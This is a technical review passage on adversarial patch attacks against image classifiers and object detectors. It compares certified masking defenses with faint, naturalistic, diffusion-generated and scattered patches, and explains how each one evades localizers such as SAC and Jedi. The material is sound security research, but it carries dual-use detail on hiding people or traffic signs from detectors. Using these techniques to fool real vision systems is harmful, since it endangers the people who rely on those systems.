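Certified defenses mask many parts of the image in turn, so that at least one mask must cover the patch, and then work out which of the resulting predictions to trust. They don't use a localizer, so the attacker has no detection threshold to stay under.

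Several of them are modeled on the classifier defense in *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which uses two rounds of masking. In the first round, the defense applies each mask on its own and compares the predicted labels. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every possible second mask to it. If the label never changes, the defense returns it; otherwise, it discards that label. If every minority label is discarded, the defense returns the majority label.

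The proof requires the classifier to be right under every pair of masks, which the defender can check on a clean, labeled image. If an attacker then adds a patch that fits inside one of the masks, the mask that covers it leaves the same pixels as on the clean image. At least one first-round label is therefore right, so the labels can't all agree on a wrong answer. The second round rejects any wrong minority label, because one of the second masks covers the patch and produces the right label. If the right label is in the minority, the first mask that produced it by covering the patch also gives the right label under every second mask, so the defense returns it. The proof holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how the attacker optimizes the patch.

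In exchange, the defender must assume a maximum patch size, and the masks have to be larger than that. A patch covering 2% of a 224-by-224 image is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions along each side, each mask must be 64 pixels wide to guarantee that one covers the whole patch, and the classifier has to recognize the object with two such masks on the image. Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a 2% patch, with 83.9% accuracy on clean images. The guarantee weakens for larger patches. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which certifies classifiers that assign several labels to an image, found that certified average precision fell almost to zero for a patch covering 32% of the image.

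Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs with normally trained classifiers, because one mask can hide the small symbol that tells two signs apart. Training on images with pairs of masks raised the figure for one network from 4.8% to 60.0%. Before that training, the certified figure was a very loose lower bound on accuracy under attack, since the same type of network still classified 74.6% of signs correctly when actually attacked with patches.

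A defender also can't use certified test accuracy to determine whether a particular incoming image is safe. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a clean image would pass the usual two-mask check, the same image must fail it once a patch has changed its label. The mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which differs from the label of the unmasked image. The paper's own defense applies up to four masks at once and can certify some attacked images, 35.1% on ImageNet for a patch size of 16 pixels.

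### One round instead of two

PatchCleanser can be slow because in the worst case it tries every pair of masks. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a single round with smaller masks, placed so densely that $k$ of them cover the patch wherever it is. If the predictions disagree, the defense returns a class that appears exactly $k$ times, or the majority class if no class does. They report certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, 13.4 percentage points above PatchCleanser with the same type of network.

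The paper's four theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover every patch position $k$ times. They don't prove that the vote comes out right, so the 75.5% is not an established lower bound. Suppose $k = 6$ and the six masks that cover the patch all give the right label. The patch can influence every other prediction. If one of those is also right, the correct class has seven votes instead of six, and a wrong class that holds the majority wins. Xiang and colleagues had added a second round to PatchCleanser because clean predictions are hard to tell from manipulated ones after a single round.

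The saving in time is also smaller than it sounds. For a 32-pixel patch, Lyu and colleagues use 48-pixel masks and $k = 3 \times 2$. Their formula then gives

$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \cdot 224}{48 - 32} \right\rceil \cdot \left\lceil \frac{2 \cdot 224}{48 - 32} \right\rceil = 42 \cdot 28 = 1{,}176$$

masked copies of every image. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs about 1,300 at worst, but only 36 when the first round is unanimous, as it usually is on clean images. Lyu and colleagues assume a known patch size and a single patch, or several close enough together to fit under one mask. They leave unknown sizes to future work.

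### Certifying a detector

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends object detectors by masking a patch without knowing its size. It divides the image along each of 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones, blacking out each side in turn, which makes 120 masked images. If a line misses the patch, one of its two masks removes the patch completely. The detector runs on all the masked images and on the original, and the defense merges the boxes, dropping those that mostly repeat a box found on the original.

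The defense can run without knowing the patch size, but certification requires a stated size and shape. For a given object, the certification procedure goes through every possible position of that patch and looks for a mask that removes the patch and still yields a box good enough to survive the merging. Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody can certify robustness against an attacker with unlimited capability. Their main results are for one square patch covering 1% of the image, and they count an object as detected if a box with the right label overlaps any part of it.

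On the PASCAL VOC dataset, with a detector tuned to find 80% of objects in clean images, the defense certified 68.0% of objects against a patch far from the object, 55.2% against one close by, and 22.5% against one that could overlap the object. On COCO, with the same detector tuned to find 60% of objects, it certified 11.7% against a patch that could overlap the object. Hiding patches usually sit on the object, so the guarantee is weakest against the most common kind of hiding attack. The defense lowered average precision on clean images by about one point.

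ObjectSeeker covers only hiding attacks. Because it adds boxes found on masked images to those found on the original, it cannot remove a false object that a patch creates. When Jing and colleagues tested it on attacks outside its assumptions, including images with several patches, it sometimes scored worse than no defense.

Each additional patch greatly increases the number of mask combinations to check. To handle two patches, Xiang and colleagues combined 40 masks in pairs, giving 1,600 combinations. Against two patches of 0.5% each, they certified 5.1% of objects when the patches could overlap them, a figure estimated from 200 images and a small sample of the possible patch positions. Zhou and colleagues note that PatchCleanser also needs more masks, four at a time, to recover the right label from an image with two patches. With 36 masks, the number of distinct combinations to check for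 each image rises from 666 for one patch to 82,251 for two. An attacker can therefore get outside what the proof covers by scattering small pieces across the image, without increasing the patch's total size.

A certificate also doesn't bring a better score against ordinary attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested YOLOv3 against a single patch optimized without regard to the defense. Person AP was 69.16% with the certified defense ObjectSeeker, 86.57% with PAD and 87.42% with NutNet, compared with 32.20% for the undefended detector. With three patches, PAD and NutNet stayed above 80%, and no result is reported for ObjectSeeker. PAD and NutNet have no proof of robustness, so only experiments can show how far their scores would fall under a better attack.

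## Attack experiments with faint and texture-matched patches

A removal defense without a certificate depends on its localizer, which an attacker can try to evade by making the patch resemble normal image content. Some attackers lower the contrast until the patch is barely visible. Others keep the patch visible but make it look like an ordinary picture, such as a dog printed on a shirt. Nearly all these experiments leave the localizer out of the loss, so they show how well an attacker can evade it using a proxy for its score.

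### Why a faint patch scores low

Suppose an attacker blends a strong pattern $q$ into the image $x$ with contrast $c$:

$$P = x + c\,(q - x)$$

The contrast $c$ ranges from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern. On a plain wall, two neighboring patch pixels differ by $c\,(q_i - q_j)$, so halving the contrast halves every brightness step inside the patch and at its edge. Local Gradients Smoothing measures these steps.

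Entropy falls more slowly as a patch gets fainter. Noise that uses all 256 brightness levels equally has an entropy of 8 bits. If the attacker may move each pixel by at most 16 levels either way, a patch on a blank wall uses at most 33 levels, so its entropy can't exceed $\log_2 33$, or about 5 bits. That still stands out on a wall with an entropy of zero. But if the background already spreads evenly over 200 adjacent levels, the same change adds at most about 0.2 bits, so the patch's location can matter as much as its faintness.

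A trained segmenter has no such formula, but its scores vary continuously with the pixels. So if every pixel of the clean image scores below the detection threshold, a patch with low enough nonzero contrast will also leave every pixel below it. This does not guarantee that the task model still errs at that contrast.

Lowering a patch's contrast weakens the attack. To first order, changing each pixel $i$ by $d_i$ changes the task loss by $\sum_i g_i d_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at that pixel. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which grows with both the contrast and the area of the patch. A mid-gray pixel can normally change by about 128 levels in either direction. Capping the change at 16 levels cuts its effect by a factor of eight, so the attacker needs about eight times as many pixels with similar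 gradients, or 16% of the image instead of 2%. The factor of eight is only a rough guide because networks are not linear over changes this large.

*IAP*, by Dutta and Zhang, includes a capped attack of this kind as a baseline. Masked projected gradient descent (MPGD) runs the standard attack inside an 84-by-84-pixel patch, 14% of the image, and changes no pixel by more than 16 levels. It made the ResNet-50 classifier label ImageNet photographs "toaster" 97.8% of the time, compared with 100% for the uncapped *LaVAN* attack. On another classifier, Swin Transformer Base, MPGD succeeded 70.5% of the time and *LaVAN* 100%. On a face recognition task with ResNet-50, MPGD succeeded 67.1% of the time and *LaVAN* 99.0%. The drop in success rate under a cap therefore varies a lot with the model and the task.

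### The Invisible Adversarial Patch

Dutta and Zhang's own attack, the Invisible Adversarial Patch, does not cap the size of its changes but places them where people are unlikely to notice them. The attacker needs the classifier's parameters and makes a new patch for each image.

The attack first chooses a location. For every possible position $(i, j)$ of a window the size of the patch, it computes a placement score

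$$G(x; i, j) = \sum_{(k,l)\,\in\,\text{window}} \frac{J_y(x; k, l)}{\mathrm{Sens}(x; k, l)}$$

and picks the position with the highest score. The numerator $J_y$ is a class localization map. It comes from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to mark the regions that contribute most to the score of a class, here the correct class $y$. The denominator estimates how easily a person would notice a change at that pixel:

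$$\mathrm{Sens} = \frac{1}{\sigma + \lambda}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\min(\sigma^x, \sigma^y)}$$

where $\sigma^x$ and $\sigma^y$ are the standard deviations of nearby pixels along the horizontal and vertical axes, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Taking the smaller of the two deviations rules out straight edges. A vertical edge varies strongly from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, and people notice changes along it.

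Dividing by the sensitivity is the same as multiplying by $\sigma + \lambda$. For example, suppose a dog's smooth nose has an average $J_y$ of 0.9 and a $\sigma$ of 0.05, while its curly coat has 0.5 and 0.2. Ignoring $\lambda$, the nose scores 0.045 per pixel and the coat scores 0.1, so the patch goes on the coat even though the classifier relies more on the nose.

The patch starts as an exact copy of the pixels beneath it. The attack then minimizes

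$$w_1\, \mathrm{CE}(\text{target class}) - w_2\, \mathrm{CE}(\text{correct class}) + w_3\, D(x, \hat{x})$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the classifier assigns a class a high probability, and $\hat{x}$ here is the patched image. The last term is a perceptual distance, the average change per patch pixel weighted by sensitivity:

$$D(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{1}{hw} \sum_{(k,l)\,\in\,\text{patch}} \mathrm{Sens}(x; k, l)\, |x_{kl} - \hat{x}_{kl}|$$

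with $h$ and $w$ the patch's height and width. A given change costs less in a busy texture than on a smooth surface.

The step that updates the patch $\delta$ is also unusual. The attack averages the gradient over the red, green and blue channels, giving one number $\bar{g}$ per pixel, and sets

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta\, \bar{g}\, \frac{\delta_t}{\mathrm{Sens}} = \delta_t \big(1 - \eta\, \bar{g}\,(\sigma + \lambda)\big)$$

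where $\eta$ is the step size. All three channels of a pixel are multiplied by the same factor, so the pixel gets brighter or darker but keeps its base color. A brown pixel of (0.60, 0.30, 0.15) multiplied by 1.2 becomes (0.72, 0.36, 0.18), with the channels still in the ratio 4:2:1. Only clipping at full brightness can change the ratio. The rule leaves the attacker 7,056 brightness factors to adjust in an 84-by-84 patch, a third of the usual 21,168 values, and a black pixel can't change at all.

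The attack stops when the classifier gives the target class a confidence of 0.9, or after 1,000 steps. If it fails, it resets the step size and tries again, up to three times. On Swin Transformer Base it took 379 steps and 19 seconds per image on average.

These patches succeeded on 99.1% to 99.6% of ImageNet images across four undefended classifiers. On ResNet-50, their structural similarity to the original pixels was 0.94, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.79 for MPGD and 0.01 for *LaVAN*.

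In this attack, almost all of the invisibility comes from the update rule, which restricts the steps the optimizer may take. When Dutta and Zhang replaced it with Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts each color channel separately, success rose from 99.4% to 100% but similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Changing the weight $w_3$ of the perceptual penalty in the loss hardly affected similarity, which was 0.943 with the penalty switched off and 0.946 at the best weight.

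The attack on Swin Transformer Base succeeded less often with smaller patches. Its success rate was 99.4% with patches covering 14% of the image, 90.7% at 4%, and 72.2% at 2%, about the size of the original *LaVAN* patches. Smaller patches were also easier to see, with a similarity of 0.64 at the smallest size. More steps partly make up for a small area. At 6% of the image, going from 500 to 3,500 steps raised success from 86.0% to 98.6% but lowered similarity from 0.870 to 0.834.

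### Six defenses that the attack never saw

Dutta and Zhang then tested six defenses that process images before ResNet-50 classifies them. Jedi, Segment and Complete (SAC in the table), and digital watermarking (DW) appeared earlier in this report. Jujutsu looks for patches in saliency maps, which show the image regions that most influence the classifier, and repaints them with a generative network. DIFFender and DiffPAD locate and repair patches with diffusion models. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier labeled "toaster" after each defense had run. GDPA is an attack that uses a generative network to blend a partly transparent patch into the image.

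| Attack | No defense | Jedi | Jujutsu | SAC | DW | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 99.1 | 46.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| *LaVAN* | 100 | 50.9 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| GDPA | 93.7 | 67.1 | 94.0 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 57.0 | 52.1 |
| MPGD | 97.8 | 68.2 | 95.1 | 11.6 | 79.0 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
| Invisible patch | 99.5 | 78.6 | 99.8 | 100 | 89.8 | 99.8 | 98.6 |

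SAC had stopped nearly everything else, and the best of the earlier attacks got past it only 11.6% of the time. The invisible patch got past it every time. (A few of its rates are slightly higher than the 99.5% with no defense, so the two tests may not have used exactly the same images.)

Using *LaVAN* as a stand-in for the non-adaptive attack gives an estimate of how much of its protection each defense kept against the invisible patch. Jedi lowered *LaVAN*'s success rate by 49 percentage points and the invisible patch's by 21, so it kept about 43% of its effect. Digital watermarking kept 21%, and the other four defenses kept 2% or less.

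Dutta and Zhang made the patches beforehand against the classifier alone, with none of these defenses in the loss. Their "white-box" access is to the classifier's parameters. The experiment therefore uses visibility to people as a proxy for the localizer's score. This makes the result more damaging for SAC, because the attacker needed neither a copy of the segmenter nor gradients through it. The result for Jedi may overstate its robustness, because an attacker who limited entropy directly might do better than 78.6%.

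Jedi may even have benefited from how the attack places its patches. The placement score favors busy textures, which tend to have high entropy, so Jedi could have masked some windows because of what was there before the patch. Running Jedi on the clean images and checking the same windows would show whether this happened.

The reason SAC caught MPGD's patches but missed the invisible ones is less clear, since both are faint. The two attacks differ in placement, penalty and update rule, and the ablations measured how visible the patches were, not whether SAC found them. One possible explanation is that MPGD, which updates each color channel separately, leaves the kind of colored noise that a segmenter learns to recognize in ordinary patches. Liu and colleagues had already tested SAC against patches with smaller pixel budgets, but in object detection, the task they built it for.

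An attack in this table also counts as a success only if the classifier gives one particular wrong label. When Jedi stopped the invisible patch, the classifier no longer labeled the image a toaster, but its new label may still have been wrong. Each patch is made for one image, so the results hold only for images the attacker can edit directly. In a test with printed patches on five kinds of object, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker and counted any wrong label as a success. With no defense running, the attack succeeded 70% of the time.

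### Searching among natural pictures

An ordinary-looking picture is a more practical disguise for a patch that has to work in print. Such naturalistic patches can be large and colorful, as long as they look like something a person might wear. Attackers usually make them by searching only among the images that a generative model can produce.

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN contains a generator $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$, the latent vector, into an image. It learns to do so by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The attack holds the generator fixed and adjusts $z$:

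$$\min_z \; L_{det}(G(z)) + 0.1\, L_{tv}(G(z))$$

The first term is the detector's highest score for a person, averaged over training images with the patch pasted onto people's clothing. The second is total variation. At each step, the attacker backpropagates the gradient through the detector and then the generator to $z$.

The generator was trained on $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, so it makes realistic images mainly when $z$ is close to zero. The attack therefore clips each element of $z$ to the range $-\tau$ to $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ lets the attacker choose from a wider range of images, including stranger ones. The usual setting of 50 is a loose limit, since 99.7% of values from that distribution lie within 3 of zero. Hu and colleagues made five patches whose latent vectors had different maximum values and asked ten people to rank them by how natural they looked. The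 less natural a patch looked, the better it hid people.

A 128-by-128 color patch has 49,152 adjustable values, but an attacker who optimizes the latent vector of the GAN that generates the patch can adjust only 120. This attacker gives up nearly all the extra dimensions that usually help with evasion.

Hu and colleagues' results show this loss of strength. The researchers score each detector against its own output on clean images, so mAP is 100% without a patch. The ordinary patch by Thys and colleagues, optimized against YOLOv2 alone, was stronger on all six detectors than the GAN patches optimized for each one. On YOLOv2, the ordinary patch lowered mAP to 2.13%, and the GAN patch lowered it to 12.06%. On YOLOv4, the scores were 12.89% and 22.63%. A plain gray square lowered mAP on YOLOv2 only to 72.66%, so most of the GAN patch's effect still comes from its content.

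Hu and colleagues think the trade-off is inevitable because detectors learn to ignore the variation found in their huge sets of training photographs, and a more natural-looking patch is closer to what they already ignore. They also suspect that the latent space is too small. When they applied all their transformations at test time, including rotation, creases, blur and occlusion, mAP was 60.44% with a patch optimized for those transformations and 63.37% with one optimized without them, only a slight gain for the attacker. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, also blame the limited latent space of GANs for the difficulty of finding patches that are at once effective, stealthy and robust. But a small space is easier for an attacker to search without gradients. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, searched a GAN's images this way to attack detectors whose parameters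 they did not use.

### Diffusion models as patch generators

Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from images and can then produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in steps, guided by a text prompt. The attack begins with a picture generated from a prompt and repeats the following loop:

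1. Add noise to the current patch, up to about the halfway point between a clean image and pure noise.
2. Remove the noise in three steps, guided by the original prompt.
3. Paste the cleaned patch onto people in the training images and run the detector.
4. Pass the gradient of the detector's highest person score back through the denoising steps, and adjust the patch.

Any adversarial detail has to survive being partly erased with noise and redrawn as a natural picture. Lin and colleagues found that too little noise gave results that resembled those of the GAN method, while too much made the gradient vanish and produced a good-looking picture that did not work as an attack. Without the text prompt, the patch stopped looking natural as it became effective.

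Lin and colleagues asked 114 people whether various patches looked natural. Their diffusion patches got 69.29% of the possible votes, Hu and colleagues' GAN patches 14.03%, and the ordinary patch by Thys and colleagues 2.63%. They also tested the patches on YOLOv2 with SAC in front of it. The ordinary patch was the strongest without a defense, at 2.68% mAP, but SAC raised mAP to 24.53%. With the GAN patch, SAC raised mAP from 12.06% to 16.32%. With the diffusion patch, mAP was 11.62% with or without SAC, making it the strongest of the three against the defense, although its loss contained no term for SAC. Lin and colleagues suggest that SAC's segmenter had learned only from noise-like patches, and Zheng and colleagues later reached a similar explanation in their benchmark.

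In this test, SAC recovered only about 22 of the 97 points lost to even the ordinary patch. The result therefore shows that a naturalistic patch can evade a segmenter that already misses most ordinary patches, but not whether it could evade one that reliably detects them.

In *AdvLogo*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a broader version of the same comparison but steered the diffusion model differently. They assume that any category of picture, such as "dog", includes some images that a detector mishandles. They alter the noise from which the model generates the patch, rather than the finished patch. The noise has to stay normally distributed or the picture degrades, so they make the changes to its Fourier transform. Each frequency coefficient depends on every point of the noise, so changing one alters every point slightly.

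At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, and uses the difference to strengthen the prompt's influence. Besides the noise, *AdvLogo* optimizes the numbers that represent the empty prompt at the first denoising step, leaving the real prompt ("a dog, 8k") unchanged. To save memory, it treats the network's noise predictions at all later steps as constants when computing gradients. With patches made on YOLOv2 and tested on six other detectors, average mAP was 73.92% for an unoptimized dog picture, 55.42% after optimizing the noise, and 44.13% after optimizing both. Optimizing the empty prompt alone barely lowered it, to 71.70%.

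Miao and colleagues made patches on each of seven detectors and tested every patch on all seven, with and without SAC, except that they did not run the GAN patch with SAC. The table averages their published scores, and a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

| Patch | Same detector | Same detector, with SAC | Other detectors | Other detectors, with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.0 | 22.6 | 46.8 | 55.3 |
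| GAN | 57.4 | not run | 59.9 | not run |
| *AdvLogo* | 34.5 | 34.7 | 47.9 | 48.3 |

SAC barely weakened *AdvLogo* patches, and Miao and colleagues conclude that their patches are more robust to defenses. This is true when the attacker doesn't have access to the detector under attack. In that setting, *AdvLogo* and ordinary patches were about equally strong without SAC, but *AdvLogo* was seven points ahead with it. An attacker with access to the detector would have done better with the ordinary patch. It remained stronger on six of the seven detectors even with SAC running, because SAC weakened it less than the naturalistic constraint weakened *AdvLogo*.

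The GAN patches did much worse here than in Hu and colleagues' own tests, leaving YOLOv2 with an AP of 38.05% instead of 12.06%. Patch size could be part of the reason. When Hu and colleagues varied a GAN patch's size relative to its wearer, the detector's AP fell from 74.60% at a scale of 0.1 to 1.64% at 0.3. Naturalistic patches, like faint ones, seem to need a large area to be effective.

### Invisible to people or to the localizer

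Dutta and Zhang tested whether people could see the patches by showing 20 pairs of images to 28 participants with a background in machine learning. Each pair had an original next to its attacked version, and they asked which image had been altered. Participants could also answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. Participants identified 94.5% of the MPGD patches and 4.2% of the invisible ones.

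The difference between human and automated detection is clearest for the MPGD patches. Participants nearly always spotted them, yet 95.1% of these attacks got through Jujutsu, 95.7% through DIFFender and 92.1% through DiffPAD. SAC, in contrast, stopped almost nine in ten. The participants may have done better partly because they could compare each image with the original, which a localizer never has.

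A localizer can also flag a patch that people don't find suspicious. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes Jedi's finding that entropy is high even in patches that look natural. A patch that looks like a dog on a T-shirt gives a person no reason to be suspicious, but a program that counts brightness levels may still flag it. The invisible patch is a weaker example, since Jedi stopped about a fifth of the attacks although people noticed hardly any of the patches.

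Dutta and Zhang also tested the common assumption that patches are detectable because they draw the classifier's attention. Averaged over four classifiers, the point of highest attention lay outside the patch in about 70% of attacked images. On ResNet-50, the classifier used in the defense tests, it lay outside in 53.7%. Jujutsu, which relies on saliency, stopped almost none of the attacks even though the peak was inside the patch in almost half of the ResNet-50 images, so a shift in attention can't be the whole reason it failed.

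### Adding the localizer to the loss

Later attacks have continued to optimize how the patch looks to people. The 2025 paper *Seeing isn't Believing* (not the 2018 paper of the same name) trains a generator to keep its patch close to a chosen seed image, both in its pixels and in the features that a fixed network extracts from it. With both terms in the loss, the attack succeeded on at least 99.89% of images across patch placements. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) penalizes the pixel-by-pixel distance between the patch and an ordinary picture. When the goal was to make a car's detector report a stop sign, a mountain scene gave poor results, while a red camellia, which has something of a stop sign's color and structure, worked well. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks detectors that combine ordinary and infrared cameras. Its loss for the visible image has separate terms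 for matching the style, local structure and color of the object's surface, along with two measures of similarity to the original.

None of these three attacks includes a localizer score in its loss. Adding one would be easy for a naturalistic patch, because the generator is differentiable and the attacker already passes a gradient back through it. With a GAN, however, the attacker would have to fool the detector, evade the localizer and keep the patch looking natural by adjusting only 120 numbers. A diffusion model offers more freedom, but each step takes more computation.

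A loss term for evading the segmenter would not help a large faint patch against SAC, since the patch already succeeds every time. The term could matter more for a patch covering 2% of the image, where the invisible patch fools the undefended classifier in only 72.2% of cases and differs much more from its surroundings. At that size, an attacker could drop the restrictions meant to hide the patch from people and use the added freedom to hide it only from the segmenter.

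## Small, split and scattered patches

An attacker can also change a patch's outline instead of its contents. Many localizers look for one compact region of a certain size, so they may miss a patch that is very small or split into several pieces, even if it has strong colors and sharp edges. *Object Hider* (2020), an entry in an attack competition, used patches with a grid of gaps to reduce the number of changed pixels, and noted that a sparse patch could then spread over a larger area. Later attacks optimize the position of each piece.

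### Why pieces are harder to find

Localizers often discard small regions to avoid false alarms. Jedi, for example, drops scattered clusters from its entropy map before it builds a mask. Averaging has a similar effect. Local Gradients Smoothing averages over 15-by-15 blocks. A 7-by-7 piece fills at most 22% of a block, so the clean pixels around it lower the average.

Some defenses also assume a shape. Shape completion looks for one square that matches the segmenter's whole mask. If an image held two equal square patches far apart, no candidate would qualify even if the segmenter had marked both perfectly, because each candidate's distance from the mask would be at least its own area. (A defender could avoid this by completing each marked region separately.)

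Certified defenses lose accuracy when they must cover more patch shapes or more than one patch. Xiang and colleagues gave PatchCleanser enough masks to cover any rectangle of up to 1% of the image, including strips a few pixels wide. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images fell to 49.8%, from 68.2% when the masks only had to cover a 1% square. It was 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square.

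A trained segmenter scores each pixel partly from the pixels around it. If it was trained only on large square patches, the patch pixels it saw were usually surrounded by more of the patch. A pixel in a small piece is surrounded mostly by ordinary scenery, so it should score lower, though how much lower depends on the training data.

Splitting a patch can also make it easier to detect. *SpaNN* compares one patch covering 20% of a person's bounding box with two copies covering 10% each. Among attacks that fooled the YOLOv2 detector, splitting the patch reduced Jedi's accuracy in distinguishing attacked photographs from clean ones, from 68.9% to 62.3%. But it raised the accuracy of NAPGuard, a network trained to detect patches as objects, from 65.9% to 70.5%. This may be because two copies give NAPGuard two chances to detect a patch. Nobody had optimized this patch to work in two pieces, so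 the test shows only the effect of splitting itself.

### The Low-Detectable Adversarial Patch

Zhu and colleagues designed the Low-Detectable Adversarial Patch (LDAP) to fool object detectors with small pieces, optimizing their shape, position and texture together. For an image $I$, the attack minimizes

$$L_{attack}(I + t \odot M) + \lambda_1 L_{area}(M) + \lambda_2 L_{texture}(t)$$

where the mask $M$ says where the pieces are and the texture $t$ says what to put there. The attack adds the texture to the image instead of pasting over it. The texture loss is the norm of $t$, so it penalizes the size of the change, much as a limit on contrast would.

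Choosing $M$ pixel by pixel would mean a yes-or-no decision for every pixel in the image. Zhu and colleagues instead build the mask from ten rectangles, each with an adjustable center, width and height. A rectangle with hard edges gives no useful gradient, because moving an edge slightly changes nothing until it crosses a pixel. They therefore soften the edges. At a distance of $u$ widths from the center, the rectangle's weight along that axis is

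$$w(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & u \le \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac12\left(1 + \cos(2\pi u - \tfrac{\pi}{2})\right) & \tfrac14 < u < \tfrac34 \\ 0 & u \ge \tfrac34 \end{cases}$$

A rectangle 20 pixels wide has full weight in its middle 10 pixels and fades to zero 15 pixels from the center. A pixel 12 pixels from the center has a weight of 0.21. Widening the rectangle to 22 pixels would raise that to 0.36, so the gradient can now be used to tell whether a wider rectangle would help the attack. The mask is a weighted sum of the ten softened rectangles, and the area loss is the sum of each rectangle's width times its height.

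The attack loss has to deal with the many overlapping candidate boxes that a detector predicts for one object before it discards the duplicates. Some earlier attacks lowered only the highest-scoring box. But the box with the highest score keeps changing during the attack, which makes the search for good positions unstable. Lowering all the boxes equally gives too much influence to inaccurate ones. Zhu and colleagues weight each candidate $b_i$ by its overlap with the true box $b_t$:

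$$L_{attack} = \sum_i \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b_t)\; C(b_i)$$

where $C(b_i)$ is the candidate's score for the correct class. Two candidates that both score 0.8, with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.3, contribute 0.72 and 0.24. To hide people from the Mask R-CNN detector, the attack had to cover 19.99% of a person's area on average when it targeted only the top box, 14.49% with equal weights, and 9.70% with overlap weights.

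The attack alternates between adjusting the rectangles and adjusting the texture, for up to 2,000 rounds. It raises $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ a little each round, so the pieces shrink and some rectangles vanish. The remaining ones do not join up. Zhu and colleagues suggest that spreading the pieces out saves more area than giving them complex shapes.

They tested LDAP on 1,454 COCO photographs of people who appeared large and unobstructed and whom every detector had found. The table compares it with attacks that use fixed positions. "Area" is the average share of the person that each attack had to cover to succeed at least 95% of the time. "Detection" is the accuracy of a separate patch detector on attacked and clean images, where 50% is chance.

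| Attack | Pieces | Faster R-CNN: area | Detection | YOLOv3: area | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 1 | 18.57% | 87.5% | 8.17% | 75.0% |
| Two stickers | 2 | 14.72% | 88.6% | 8.42% | 78.0% |
| Four rectangles | 4 | 12.82% | 91.0% | 6.96% | 83.2% |
| Patterns on body parts | 7 | 10.12% | 89.8% | 5.74% | 85.3% |
| LDAP | up to 10 | 9.36% | 73.1% | 5.61% | 62.5% |

When Zhu and colleagues capped the patch area at 10% of the person's area, LDAP hid 63.6% of people from Faster R-CNN, compared with 6.2% for the single patch.

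The fixed layouts with more pieces mostly needed less area, but the patch detector caught them more easily than the single patch. These attacks also differ in placement and loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, but it suggests that splitting a patch is not enough to hide it. The texture penalty seems to matter more. When Zhu and colleagues kept LDAP's pieces in place and removed the penalty, patch-detection accuracy for Faster R-CNN rose from 73.4% to 85.3%. It was 81.8% when they kept the penalty but used a single patch in a fixed position.

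The results were similar on 1,096 frames of driving video from the D²-City dataset. To make a car disappear, LDAP had to cover 2.8% to 4.7% of it on average, depending on the detector, compared with 6.2% to 17.4% for a single central patch. The patch detector's accuracy was 65.1% to 79.6% against LDAP and 82.0% to 90.6% against the single patch. Zhu and colleagues also tried to shift the car's predicted box sideways, as if the car were in another lane. This required covering more of the car, 7.9% to 11.7%, and the patch detector's accuracy was 62.5% to 80.0%.

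The patch detector in these tests is a small classifier, trained on 500 attacked and 500 clean images for COCO, that classifies each image as a whole and doesn't locate the patch. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of an LDAP patch a removal defense would mask. A segmenter might do worse, because it has to mark each piece, while a classifier can combine weak signs from all of them. It might also do better, because its training data show which pixels belong to a patch. LDAP's loss doesn't include the classifier's score, so an attacker with a copy of the classifier could probably have lowered its accuracy further.

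### A patch cut into quarters

An attack on a filter with known rules provides a more direct test. *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) describes the filter, which was built for images from a driving simulator that come with depth maps. The evaluation team of GARD, a US military research program on the robustness of AI, designed a gray patch divided by a white cross eight pixels wide to get around the filter.

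The cross was aimed at a filter that looks for large regions of fine detail. The filter scores each 8-by-8 window by its high-frequency content, meaning rapid changes in brightness, and ignores windows that contain an edge in the depth map. It then finds the largest connected region of high scores and blacks out the rectangle around it if the region covers at least 3,000 pixels, fills at least 70% of the rectangle, and has enough fine detail on average. A cross through a 100-by-100 patch would leave four 46-by-46 pieces of 2,116 pixels each, all too small to be blacked out. The cross may not work perfectly, because the filter also smooths its scores over 17 pixels, which could rejoin the pieces.

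Removing the color was meant to evade two other rules. One blacks out any pixel whose 9-by-9 neighborhood contains many different hues and has high average saturation. Gray has no saturation, so a gray patch never triggers this rule. The other replaces colors that are rare in the training images with the nearest common color. Only 1,362 of 4,096 color ranges count as common, but in street scenes many of those are presumably grays.

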